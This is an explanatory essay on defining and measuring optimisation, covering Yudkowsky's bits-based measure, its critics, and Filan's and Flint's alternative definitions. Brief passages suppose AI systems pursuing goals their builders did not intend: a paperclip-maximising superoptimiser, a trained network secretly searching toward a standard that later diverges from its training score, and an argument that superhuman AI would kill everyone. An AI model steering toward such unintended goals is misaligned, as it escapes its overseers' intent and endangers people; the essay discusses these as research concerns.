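# Optimisation as steering the future by a preference ordering, and what it says about planning

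## What it means to steer the future by a preference ordering

An optimising process moves some part of the world into states that rank high in an order of preference and would rarely come about otherwise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out this definition in a series of blog posts in 2008. It appeals because it lets us ask how strongly something pushes the future in some direction without first settling whether it has a mind. The definition covers people, companies, chess programs and, more contentiously, the evolution of species.

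To *steer* the future by a preference ordering is to make the outcomes that rank high in the ordering more likely than they would otherwise be. An *outcome* is a possible future state of the world, or of the part of it under study, and a *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better. For example, a cook might prefer a soft omelette to a rubbery one, a rubbery one to a burnt one, and a burnt one to egg on the floor. Eggs left in an empty kitchen for an hour won't become an omelette, but a cook who wants one will very probably make it, using oil if there is no butter. The ordering doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than the next, which the 2024 post *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* counts as a serious limitation.

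The "otherwise" matters because people can get what they want without steering anything. Someone who wants their coffee to cool and leaves it on the table gets what they wanted, but the coffee would have cooled anyway.

The definition puts almost no limit on what the ordering can be, and nobody needs to have it in mind. A reader of *Optimization*, the 2008 post in which Yudkowsky summarised the idea, objected that if we can suppose any preferences we like, all behaviour counts as optimisation. An egg that rolls off a counter, for example, would be optimising for being on the floor. Yudkowsky answered that it makes sense to attribute preferences to a system only when doing so helps an observer predict what will happen, or at least be more surprised by some outcomes than by others. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, from October 2008, he added that there must be no better description that leaves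 preferences out, as there is for the egg, whose fall is explained by gravity. He admitted that this tests what the observer knows more than it tests the physics. The definition therefore does rule some things out, but two observers who know different things can reasonably disagree about whether to apply it.

A preference ordering also cannot contain a cycle. *Optimization* gives an example from biology in which one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the original. A population going round that loop keeps changing but does not move up any ordering. To tell whether preferences are circular, one has to describe the outcomes fully. A commenter imagined a jailer who comes by every few hours offering food, water or a good book. The prisoner will choose differently from one visit to the next without being inconsistent, because giving food to a hungry prisoner and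 giving it to a full one lead to different outcomes.

The cook thinks ahead, which the definition does not require. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that a system considers before carrying it out. *Planning* means choosing a plan by comparing the predicted outcomes of several. An *agent* is a system that chooses its actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. A planner is an optimising process if it makes a high-ranking outcome more likely. A cook who carefully follows a misprinted recipe has planned but has not optimised. Much optimisation also happens without a plan, as when natural selection produced eyes and wings. The research group Dovetail describes an agent as a special type of optimisation process, in contrast to a ball that rolls into a valley. That seems right for agents that are any good at achieving their goals.

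Another commenter on the 2008 post pointed out that how good a car one person can build depends on the discoveries and parts available in the surrounding society. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was partly why he spoke of optimisation processes and not just of optimisers. His example was a nuclear power plant, which requires an economy and a history of science, even if much of the effort comes at the end.

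### From torpedoes to "optimization"

Attempts to describe purpose without appealing to minds predate Yudkowsky's posts. By the 1940s, scientists generally distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, largely because it seemed to place causes after their effects. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to keep the useful part of teleology by looking only at how an object and its surroundings affect each other. On their account, behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a clock does not. Although a clock runs in an orderly way and its makers had a purpose, it does not move toward any final condition.

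The torpedo works by negative feedback. It uses signals from the target to detect how far off course it is, and corrects by that margin. Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to a wartime anti-aircraft predictor that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. He regards the essay as central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

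Feedback explains failures as well as successes. When a machine corrects an overshoot, it can overshoot in the other direction, and the swings grow until it misses its target altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. These patients seem normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, their hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. Based on this similarity, the researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

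Feedback is awkward, however, as a general account of purpose. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement on the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also held that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, in the weaker sense that some signal from the goal must arrive at some time. The 2008 definition covers the strike whether or not anything corrects it midway, because snakes that strike end up with frogs far more often than they otherwise would. An ordering is also more forgiving than a single final condition, because a process can bring about a fairly high-ranked outcome without reaching the top one.

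The 1943 essay did draw one distinction that planning needs, between reacting to a target and predicting where it will be. An amoeba follows whatever source it is reacting to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. The cat uses prediction to serve a goal, but this is not yet planning in the full sense, because nothing in the example requires the cat to compare routes.

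Yudkowsky arrived at his version through a concern about terminology. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he discussed what a superintelligent machine should be built to do, and began by warning that "superintelligence" was a misleading name for it and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The wiki entry *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, by Zack_M_Davis, Grognor, greenrd and others, gives the usual reason for using the phrase, which is that "artificial intelligence" tends to make people picture something like a human being.

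There is some evidence that the word has this effect. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, collected psychological studies in which laypeople associated intelligence with being creative, socially competent and careful, and with not being dishonest. They found a similar association in the work of an AI researcher, J. Storrs Hall, who had suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people and cited as partial evidence that criminality falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that the causes of that correlation lie in human brains and societies and need not apply to machines. Their substitute term was "machine superoptimizer". A machine superoptimizer with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would be very good at making them, but one could not infer from this whether it would be honest or would ever decide it had made enough.

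Yudkowsky says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he reached the full generalisation through a science-fiction story he never finished. In 2002 he had been thinking of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, because one has foresight and the other is blind. For the story he needed a device that was neither, a physical effect that narrowed what could happen. This made him ask what the three had in common, and he concluded that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible. He preferred this description to "achieving goals" because people who picture a goal, unlike people who picture the device, also picture someone who wants it, and then wonder whether that someone could be persuaded to want something nicer.

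By October 2008, in *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky was treating intelligence as one kind of optimisation process. He saw planning the same way, describing it in *Optimization* as "hitting tiny targets in a huge search space". A planner has a great many possible next actions, and very few of them lead to the outcome it wants. The smaller the target a process hits, the more optimising it has done, and he proposed measuring this in bits.

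### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book divides the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Its online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains that they divide it this way because predictions can be judged impartially, while steering can be judged that way only after somebody specifies a destination.

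Scoring predictions takes a little care. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an eight in ten chance that the sky is blue, and earns points equal to the probability they gave to whatever turns out true. Honesty earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points on average. (The supplement has 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Claiming to be certain of blue earns 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. The remedy is to score by the logarithm of the probability. If the real chance is $p$ and the forecaster announces $q$, the average score is

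$$p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

and this is highest when $q = p$. With base-2 logarithms and $p = 0.8$, honesty scores about −0.72 and a claim of 90 per cent about −0.79. A claim of certainty runs a one in five risk of an infinite penalty. Other rules reward honesty too, but the logarithm has a further property that Yudkowsky and Soares say no other rule shares: a forecast about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground earns the same total whether one treats it as a single question with four answers or as two questions.

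Good predictors that start from the same information should therefore converge on similar predictions, whereas bad predictors can err in many different ways. For example, any competent system trained to predict the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will predict blue, grey or the dark of night.

Agents that steer well need not aim for the same outcome. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza on the table is a failure if Alice ordered it and a success if Bob did. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter. They do not claim that everything else about steering is equally arbitrary, since an instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where they will want to go. For people who build AI, this means that more data and computing power may well correct a system's mistaken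 predictions but will not correct a mistaken destination. A system that steers skilfully toward the wrong place is not making a mistake by any measure internal to the system.

The two kinds of work can distort each other. In Aesop's fable, a fox jumps for some grapes, cannot reach them and decides they were probably sour. His failure to get the grapes has changed his belief about how they taste. Yudkowsky and Soares add a sequel in which a rabbit who can jump higher offers to fetch the grapes for a small payment, and the fox refuses, still insisting that they are sour. Either he wasted energy jumping for them or he is now passing up something he wants.

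*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in the magazine Reason, objects to defining intelligence as both prediction and steering. It argues that understanding and acting are separate capacities, and that a definition combining them assumes the book's conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take but cannot clear the traffic. The reviewer says that to steer, a system also needs feedback, memory, some means of acting and goals that persist.

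The supplement's reply is that good prediction itself takes planning. A system that wants better predictions in physics may have to design an experiment, build the apparatus, and find stronger magnets when the first ones prove too weak. Even deciding what to think about next is a small act of steering. The reviewer had read this and was not persuaded, objecting that the ability to run experiments would make a weather model more accurate but would not give it control over the weather.

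Both points seem correct, and they are compatible. The reply shows that a strong enough predictor will probably have to steer something, if only its instruments and its own computations, as a weather model would if it launched its own balloons. It does not show that the steering goes any further, or toward what end, and finding that out would require examining the particular system. Reason's reviewer gave large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as an example of pure prediction and said they have no ability to act in the world. But by late 2026 such models, working as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a system trained to predict can evidently come to do more than predict.

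In response to the charge of winning by definition, Yudkowsky and Soares say that others may use the word "intelligence" as they please. They compare it to "engine". A physicist might explain that term by pointing to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel as examples, and to a rock as a non-example. The physicist would define an engine as something that turns other kinds of energy into motion, and would leave out the parts inside because they have almost nothing in common. Similarly, the stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers chessboards, but they are nothing alike inside. Since a definition of this sort specifies a result and leaves the mechanism open, a good way to test it is to apply it to things that work in very different ways and check whether it includes something it should not or misses something it should include.

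## A car's design: measuring how unlikely a good result was

A parked car is a convenient first example because we can examine the finished result without considering how anyone arrived at it. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* uses a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. Almost no arrangements of that many atoms would make a car. Someone who tried one random arrangement in every Planck interval, a unit of time far shorter than any clock can measure, would need many times the age of the universe to produce even a wheeled wagon. About $8 \times 10^{60}$ Planck intervals have passed since the Big Bang, so the chance of a wagon on any single try must be much smaller than one in $10^{60}$.

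Good cars are rare even among possible cars. If a mechanic took apart a Corolla's air conditioner and reassembled it at random, it would almost never work, and most drivers would rank the car lower. The Corolla is therefore optimised, but it isn't optimal, because a tiny fraction of possible designs would be faster, safer and more economical. Yudkowsky didn't mean "optimised" as praise, and said the same of the Hillman Minx, an old British family car. Even a wooden wagon is optimised in this sense, since nobody could build one by sawing and nailing boards at random.

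### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky measures how unlikely a good result was by counting all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that came about, then dividing by the total number of outcomes. The probability of the exact result wouldn't distinguish a Corolla from a heap of scrap, because the exact arrangement of atoms in either one is extremely improbable. Yudkowsky's measure does distinguish them, because very few arrangements are as good as the Corolla, while a great many are as good as the scrap.

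Simple counting treats every outcome as equally likely. A 2023 post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, allows for unequal chances by using a *baseline distribution*, meaning the probabilities that the outcomes would have if the optimising process were absent. The *optimisation power* behind an outcome $x$ is then

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

where $P$ is the baseline probability. The answer comes out in bits.

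The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that anyone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also gives every bit the same meaning. Each bit halves the remaining probability, as the researcher Alex Altair explains in his 2023 *Draft* of an introduction to optimisation. A result at the 50th percentile of the baseline scores one bit, and a result at the 75th percentile scores two.

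Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a process reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0. If the baseline instead gave the top two outcomes a combined probability of 1/2, the same result would score only 1 bit. Chance would match or beat a 20-bit result about once in a million tries ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576).

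An outcome's score depends on how many possible outcomes are at least as good, including ties. Altair imagines someone who flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible. Three heads scores 3 bits. Two heads scores 1 bit, because four of the eight possible sequences have at least two heads. One head scores about 0.19 bits.

A random pick from eight equally likely outcomes scores about 1.09 bits on average, not zero, because the score can't go below zero and lucky picks raise the average. A single result of one or two bits is therefore no sign of optimisation. A process that reliably reaches the worst outcome scores zero every time, which is worse than chance.

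Yudkowsky says that highly optimised events are strong evidence for the processes that produce them, but a commenter on his post pointed out an exception. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would score at least 100 bits, and we find a result that scores 10. Chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries, yet this one is evidence against an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done much better. To decide whether an optimiser was at work, we have to compare how likely the result is with one and without one. The score measures only how likely it is without one.

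Another commenter liked that scores for independent systems add up, though whether they do depends on how the rankings are combined. Suppose two systems each have four equally likely outcomes and each reaches its second-best. Each scores 1 bit on its own. If "as good" means as good in both systems, a random pair of outcomes qualifies with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the joint score is 2 bits, the sum of the separate scores. But this ranking is incomplete, because it doesn't rank a pair of second-best outcomes against a best and a worst.

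To get a complete ranking, we could give each system 4 points for its best outcome, down to 1 for its worst, and add the points. Two second-best outcomes make 6 points. Of the sixteen possible pairs, six have at least 6 points: 4+4, 4+3, 3+4, 3+3, 4+2 and 2+4. The joint score is now $\log_2(16/6)$, or about 1.4 bits. It has fallen because the best outcome in one system can now make up for the third-best in the other, so more pairs count as at least as good.

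Adding scores can also mislead when a system does the same job repeatedly. If a robot earns 3 bits for solving a puzzle, it earns 30 for solving ten, but it has hardly become ten times as powerful. The commenter who raised this suggested measuring a system's power by its expected score on a single occasion. Yudkowsky noticed that people tend to go further and give credit only once for writing a chess program such as IBM's Deep Blue, however many games it wins.

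### Choosing the baseline

The Corolla's score depends on what it is compared with. Compared with random arrangements of atoms, it scores far more than 200 bits, which is equivalent to about one chance in $10^{60}$. Compared with the other cars in a showroom, half of which might be at least as good, it scores about one bit. Nobody could calculate the first figure exactly, and Yudkowsky accepted that outside small, formal problems the measure is an ideal for other methods to approximate.

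Some critics are suspicious of the measure because the score depends on which outcomes are counted as possible. A program that has to print a whole number, and prefers smaller ones, will print 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there were $10^{10}$ possible numbers and the score is about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, the score doubles to 66 bits, although the task is no harder. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised this problem in 2012. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme case. If the possible outcomes include one in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in various ways, and the first is ranked top, then everything in the universe counts as a superb optimiser.

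The baseline distribution deals with the second example, because outcomes that would never have happened don't count, however many of them we list. It helps less with the printer, because without the program nothing would be printed. The 33 bits come from comparing the program with a random number generator, and nothing about the printer requires that comparison. Altair accepts that the measure depends on the choice of baseline. A spacecraft that returns to Earth does extremely well compared with a random position in space, but less well compared with a random orbit it could have reached with the same fuel. He concludes that the measure is relative to whichever baseline we care about, and that the more we assume about a system, the less surprising its success will be.

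Some readers find it odd that a robot's steering should depend on anybody's assumptions. Suppose you think a messy room, if left alone, has one chance in 2,048 of being tidy by the end of the day. A robot that tidies it then scores 11 bits. One objection is that if you had known everything about the robot, its success would not have surprised you, so a person with complete knowledge would see no optimisation anywhere.

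The baseline describes the room without the robot, so learning more about that room can raise the score. If you come to believe that the room had only a one-in-a-million chance of becoming tidy on its own, the robot scores about 20 bits. You can also compare against a real room instead of an imagined one, by putting the robot in one messy room and leaving a similar room alone.

This seems a good answer for a room and a robot, but it is harder to apply to the Corolla, because "the process" could be absent in several ways. Without its designers, Toyota would presumably have made a slightly different car. Without Toyota, its customers would have bought another make. Without any engineering, there would only be piles of ore. Armstrong also noticed that a complete state of the world includes the optimising process itself. No world without the robot is exactly the same as a world with it, so we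 must decide which differences to ignore before we can say that one is as good as another.

People also judge results against an informal baseline. Yudkowsky suggests that a solution a person can see at once seems probable to them, and therefore unimpressive, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress, because they were comparing machines with what any person finds obvious, and everything below that level looked stupid to them.

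### Rare is not the same as difficult

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in 2008 that the size of the target is not enough. A tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope leading all the way to the best point. A larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead the wrong way.

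A commenter called Toby gave an example under *Measuring Optimization Power* in which the easier task scores more bits. One program has to output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Another program has to output ten million binary digits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though this task is much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code.

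Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because we can immediately think of a short program that does it. For someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed, it would be the harder of the two. In his view, difficulty depends on who is searching and how, so he preferred to define the score without reference to difficulty and build notions such as "impressive" on top of that score. Another commenter had suggested to Legg that one could convert hard spaces into easy ones before comparing them. Legg answered that this is always possible, since one can list the points in order of desirability and pick the first, but that making the list requires solving the problem already.

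Legg is right that the score does not measure difficulty, and Yudkowsky more or less agreed. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also from 2008, he wrote that some spaces are easier to search than others, and that he would handle this by asking how hard it is to find a good search method for the space. He saw no absolute standard of easiness other than random selection. The score measures how far a result lies from what the baseline would give, which is not enough to determine how clever the search was.

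The debate under Armstrong's 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power* produced a clearer example. Finding the number that must be added to 17 to make 50 is easy, while finding the combination of true and false values that makes a long logical formula true, a task known as SAT, can be extremely hard. But if the two problems are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of being right, solving either earns the same number of bits. The measure can therefore rate a pocket calculator as highly as a machine that could solve any SAT problem, so it is not much help in judging algorithms.

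Exhaustive search raises a similar worry. A program that tries every possibility and keeps the best gets the highest possible score without doing anything clever. A defender of the measure replied that this holds only if the program has unlimited time. If someone destroys the machine after a year and it has produced nothing by then, it scores zero. The critic answered that the algorithm then has no definite score, because ten minutes of exhaustive search would score differently from ten years. They ended up close to agreement. The score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware, power supply and available time, and not to an algorithm by itself.

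### Money, tools and buttons

If the score belongs to a whole system, it must also depend on what the system owns. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that it was unclear how this quantity differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader imagined giving the village idiot the password to a huge abandoned bank account. He could then get far more of what he wants than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent. A brilliant AI stored on a disk with no connection to the outside world would score nothing.

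Yudkowsky immediately replied to Hanson that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimisation power. Armstrong observed that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, and thought this was right if we want to know how powerful a system actually is.

One could try to remove the effect of tools by using a different baseline, in which the same system keeps its body and possessions but acts at random. A strong man then gets no extra credit for being able to lift things. The idiot still gets credit for the password, however, since random typing would almost never produce it. The new baseline also makes a driver who leaves the car parked look highly skilled, because a car whose controls move at random will soon crash.

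A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrated the problem with two buttons that are equally hard to press. One creates the best possible world by your standards, and the other gives you a taco. If the baseline is that nobody presses anything, pressing the first button scores vastly higher than pressing the second, and as high as decades of work that led to the same world. If the baseline is that someone presses one of the two at random, the best world scores only 1 bit. Both figures seem defensible, because the large one includes the work of whoever built the button, while the small one covers only the choice between buttons.

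A large effort can also earn a low score. Another reader described an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from coming up heads on its next flip. The AI can score at most about 1 bit, because the coin probably had a one-in-two chance of not coming up heads anyway. That limit holds even if the AI vaporises the coin, builds a vast structure around a star for energy, and searches the universe forever to make sure the coin is gone. The example raises a concern about using the score to measure how much a system will disrupt the world.

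Armstrong wanted to use the score in a similar way and found a similar gap. He wrote that it reflects how hard it would be to find a solution by chance, but not how good the solution is. If an AI's plan takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human plan but is only slightly better, he argued, we have no reason to fear the AI. One reply was that this is a fact about the problem being solved. Suppose a plan's value is its chance of success, and half of all plans have at least a 99 per cent chance. One bit is enough to find one of those, and another hundred bits can add at most one percentage point, but an ordering doesn't show how small that improvement is.

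He also worried that the score depends on how ambitious a system's goal is. Suppose one AI's goal is to compose a brilliant sonnet, and the goal of a second, otherwise identical AI is to compose one while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. The first can fully succeed, while the second will probably fail and so score lower, although it might do far more damage in the attempt. A low score may therefore mean that a system is weak, or only that its goal is nearly impossible.

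### Intelligence as efficient optimisation

Yudkowsky answered most of these objections more fully by defining intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, which means judging a system by how good its results are given the resources it used. He contrasted this with a proposal he had heard from a senior AI researcher to measure a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input. Yudkowsky thought this was like judging programmers by how many lines of code they write. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had said that we should regard those lines as spent, not produced, and Yudkowsky thought the same of processing power.

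Yudkowsky first suggested dividing the optimisation power by the resources. Hanson said that this made little sense, and Yudkowsky soon conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that it was "handwaving". He gave the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed.

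A little arithmetic supports him. A trillion random guesses will typically turn up something about as rare as one in a trillion, which is worth 40 bits. If each guess takes one operation, the first mind does no better than guessing. Doubling the number of guesses adds 1 bit, so guessing would get the second mind to about 41 bits, but it reaches 80. This is also why exhaustive search does so badly once resources count, since each extra bit takes as many operations as all the previous ones together.

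Hanson's alternative was the economist's production function, which relates a system's output on a task to all its inputs and shows how much more output an extra unit of each input would bring. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for minds, because ideas and memories don't come in interchangeable units as computing time does. Two copies of an essay, for example, are worth about as much as one. Economists can value such inputs at market prices, but then somebody in the market has to do the valuing, and one can hardly use an economy's own prices to measure its intelligence. Yudkowsky said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it gets better results with the same resources. If it gets better results but also uses more resources, there may be no way to say which is more intelligent.

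That is a considerable retreat from a number in bits, though probably a wise one. It also departs from how people normally use the word "intelligence". One reader compared an AI that runs on a supercomputer and thinks at a third-grade level with an AI that runs on a phone, thinks at a second-grade level and uses a thousandth of the resources. Most people would call the supercomputer's AI more intelligent, however wasteful it is. Yudkowsky could reply that they mean optimisation power, which he already had a way to measure.

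The other half of the definition is the range of domains. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who has watched both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger. Deep Blue steered chessboards better than the world champion and could do nothing else, so by this standard it was not very intelligent. Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a similar definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but Yudkowsky's also accounts for the resources the agent uses.

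The range of domains cannot include everything, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. People do well in a world with fairly simple regularities, and would do no better than chance in a world without any. Toby asked Yudkowsky which domains he meant to include. The choice matters because a person may be better than a given program at throwing spears and worse at arithmetic, so which one counts as more intelligent depends on how much weight each skill gets.

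## A bottle cap, a rolling ball and a building crew: which systems count as optimising

A bottle cap keeps in water that would otherwise sooner or later evaporate or spill. It therefore brings about an outcome that would be unlikely without it, but hardly anyone would call it an optimiser. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, used this example in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) and gave Abram Demski most of the credit for it. Filan was criticising definitions based only on how much better things turn out than if the system were missing or did something random, and he counted Yudkowsky's among them.

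Filan worried that someone who trains a neural network to earn a high score may unknowingly produce one that does its own search for good actions, judging them by a standard that has matched the score so far but could later differ from it. Filan wanted to recognise such a network from its code before anyone ran it. A definition based on results is little help with that, because there are no results until the network runs.

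Filan conceded that the cap doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky's definition, which excludes anything that has a simpler description without preferences. For the cap, that description is "a rigid object of a certain shape". But he was uncomfortable with this defence. A program might search for good moves in a clumsy way that lets anyone with its source code predict every blunder, and he thought it should still count as an optimiser.

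So Filan offered his liver as a harder case. A liver is too complicated to have a short description, and if his stopped working, he would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, his liver could do hardly anything else that would leave him richer. Judged by results alone, it is therefore very good at maximising his bank balance.

Readers proposed several fixes. One suggested that if a thing does better than its absence would, this shows that an optimiser produced it, not that it is an optimiser. Filan replied that Holiday Inns could not exist without the earth's crust, which was not produced by anything trying to create hotels. Another reader said an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and use what it senses to choose between them so that some quantity tends to rise. The bottle cap fails this test because it senses nothing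 and can do only one thing. The liver senses the blood but not the bank account, so it doesn't count as optimising the bank balance. This seems the most promising fix, but it requires looking inside the system.

In biology, Bourrat and Barron (2026) use a related test in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. To decide whether a living thing is a candidate for having goals, they imagine moving it somewhere else within its normal surroundings. A bacterium or a hive of bees will usually carry on, but an organ will die unless a surgeon reconnects it, so a liver is a poor candidate.

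Definitions based on results also exclude some systems that should count as optimising. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if Filan vanishes or starts to play badly. Filan's side would be more likely to win without him, yet he is plainly not trying to lose. One reader answered that if Filan cared only about his side winning, keeping Shin out of the game really would be a mistake. That may be so, but someone who makes this mistake is still optimising.

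The most useful reply to the bottle cap example came from a reader who imagined a superintelligent cap, with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. No human could get it off. Both caps keep the water in under normal conditions, but the ordinary cap does so in a much narrower range of circumstances.

### Interfering with the system

Alex Flint built a definition on this difference in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He asks what happens when somebody interferes with the system, rather than comparing the world with and without it. He defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move into a small *target set* of states from anywhere in a much larger set, its *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on.

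His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess $x$ and tries to make $(x^2-2)^2$ as small as possible. The slope of that function is $4x(x^2-2)$, and on each round the program moves the guess a little way downhill:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - s \cdot 4x(x^2-2)$$

Flint uses a step size $s$ of 0.001, which takes over a thousand rounds. With $s = 0.05$ the guesses run 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410, and after ten rounds the guess is right to five decimal places.

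Suppose someone overwrites the guess with 2 when it has reached 1.410. The next round gives 1.2, and the one after that 1.334, so the program retraces its path. The interruption delays the answer by four rounds but doesn't change it. Most software doesn't recover like this. If you overwrite a variable that a web server is using, the server will probably crash or send out something wrong.

The basin is smaller than the one Flint gives, which is every number the computer can represent. If you overwrite the guess with a small negative number, the program settles on −1.414, whose square is also 2. If you overwrite it with 0, where the slope is zero, the program stops at once. With his step size, any guess above about 22.4 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last, until the numbers become too large for the computer. This doesn't undermine his definition, because he says that every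 basin has an edge and that a system dies when it goes over that edge.

Flint gives the similar example of a crew building a house in a sealed chamber, with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to build. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the workers notice in the morning and rebuild it. The target set contains the arrangements of matter in which the house matches the blueprint. The basin is much larger because it contains every arrangement with a healthy crew and usable materials.

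A ball in a valley qualifies too. Wherever in the valley you put the ball, and however you knock it as it rolls, it ends up at the bottom. Billiard balls don't qualify, because if you move one while they are in motion they all come to rest somewhere else. Nor does a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push. (Flint later gives an orbiting satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that attracts nearby paths. That looks like a slip, for the same reason.)

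Because so many systems qualify, Flint grades optimising systems on three scales. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. *Duality* is how far one can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target while leaving it just as effective.

The ball does poorly on all three. It recovers from a change of position or speed, but not from being carved into a cube. No separate part of the system does the optimising, and no microscopic change will send the ball to another spot. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can cope with much more. For example, a barrier across the slope would stop the ball alone, but a capable robot would lift it over. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*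 (2023) treats this kind of detour, in which a system temporarily moves away from its goal in order to reach it, as a hallmark of intelligent behaviour.

The robot also brings new weaknesses. One wrong bit in its memory may disable it, and a sign error in a particular place may make it carry the ball to the highest point it can find. The second weakness, retargetability, is also what makes robots useful, because people can set the target themselves.

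A tree is harder to classify. Flint imagines one in a sealed box a hundred metres on each side, with soil and air. It will grow toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and often from a stump. He thought no machine could match this. If you cut off a branch, the tree will still grow to full size, though its final form will be different. Yet no part of the tree is the engine. Even the DNA doesn't qualify, because every cell has a copy and damage to a few copies makes little difference. This also makes the tree hard to retarget, since you would have to edit all the cells at once to get leaves of another shape. The building crew is more like the robot, because the workers are easy to tell from the bricks and a different blueprint gives a different house.

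Flint says an ordinary bottle cap doesn't count as optimising because its target set and its basin are the same set of states, those in which all the water is inside. A molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. A critic objected that this depends on where one draws the basin, and imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out. Such a cap would need a power supply, since a passive one would break the second law of thermodynamics. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually collect in the bottle, so the cap would qualify as long as the basin included the whole room. The objection doesn't seem to be a problem for Flint, because the one-way cap does gather stray water, while the ordinary cap fails wherever one draws the basin.

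Flint says it is confused to ask whether the liver is an optimiser. A person working to make money and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and the liver is a part that system needs. Asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Flint concludes that we shouldn't expect "is X an optimiser?" to always have an answer.

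That is reasonable for livers, but Filan wanted to find out what a particular component, a trained network, was doing without running it. Flint's test applies to the whole system, and someone has to run that system or be able to predict what it would do. Filan agreed that the test handles his Go game, at least against a weaker opponent. But in a later review of his own post, he still held that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, and he knew of no definition that captured it.

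### Unknown worlds, sudden answers and endless goals

Flint's and Yudkowsky's definitions don't cover the same systems. A cup of coffee that cools to room temperature, and cools again whenever someone reheats it, is an optimising system by Flint's test, although it would cool without anyone steering it. A snake's strike at a frog counts as optimising for Yudkowsky. The strike alone fails Flint's test because nothing corrects it on the way, but a snake that will hunt again tomorrow passes.

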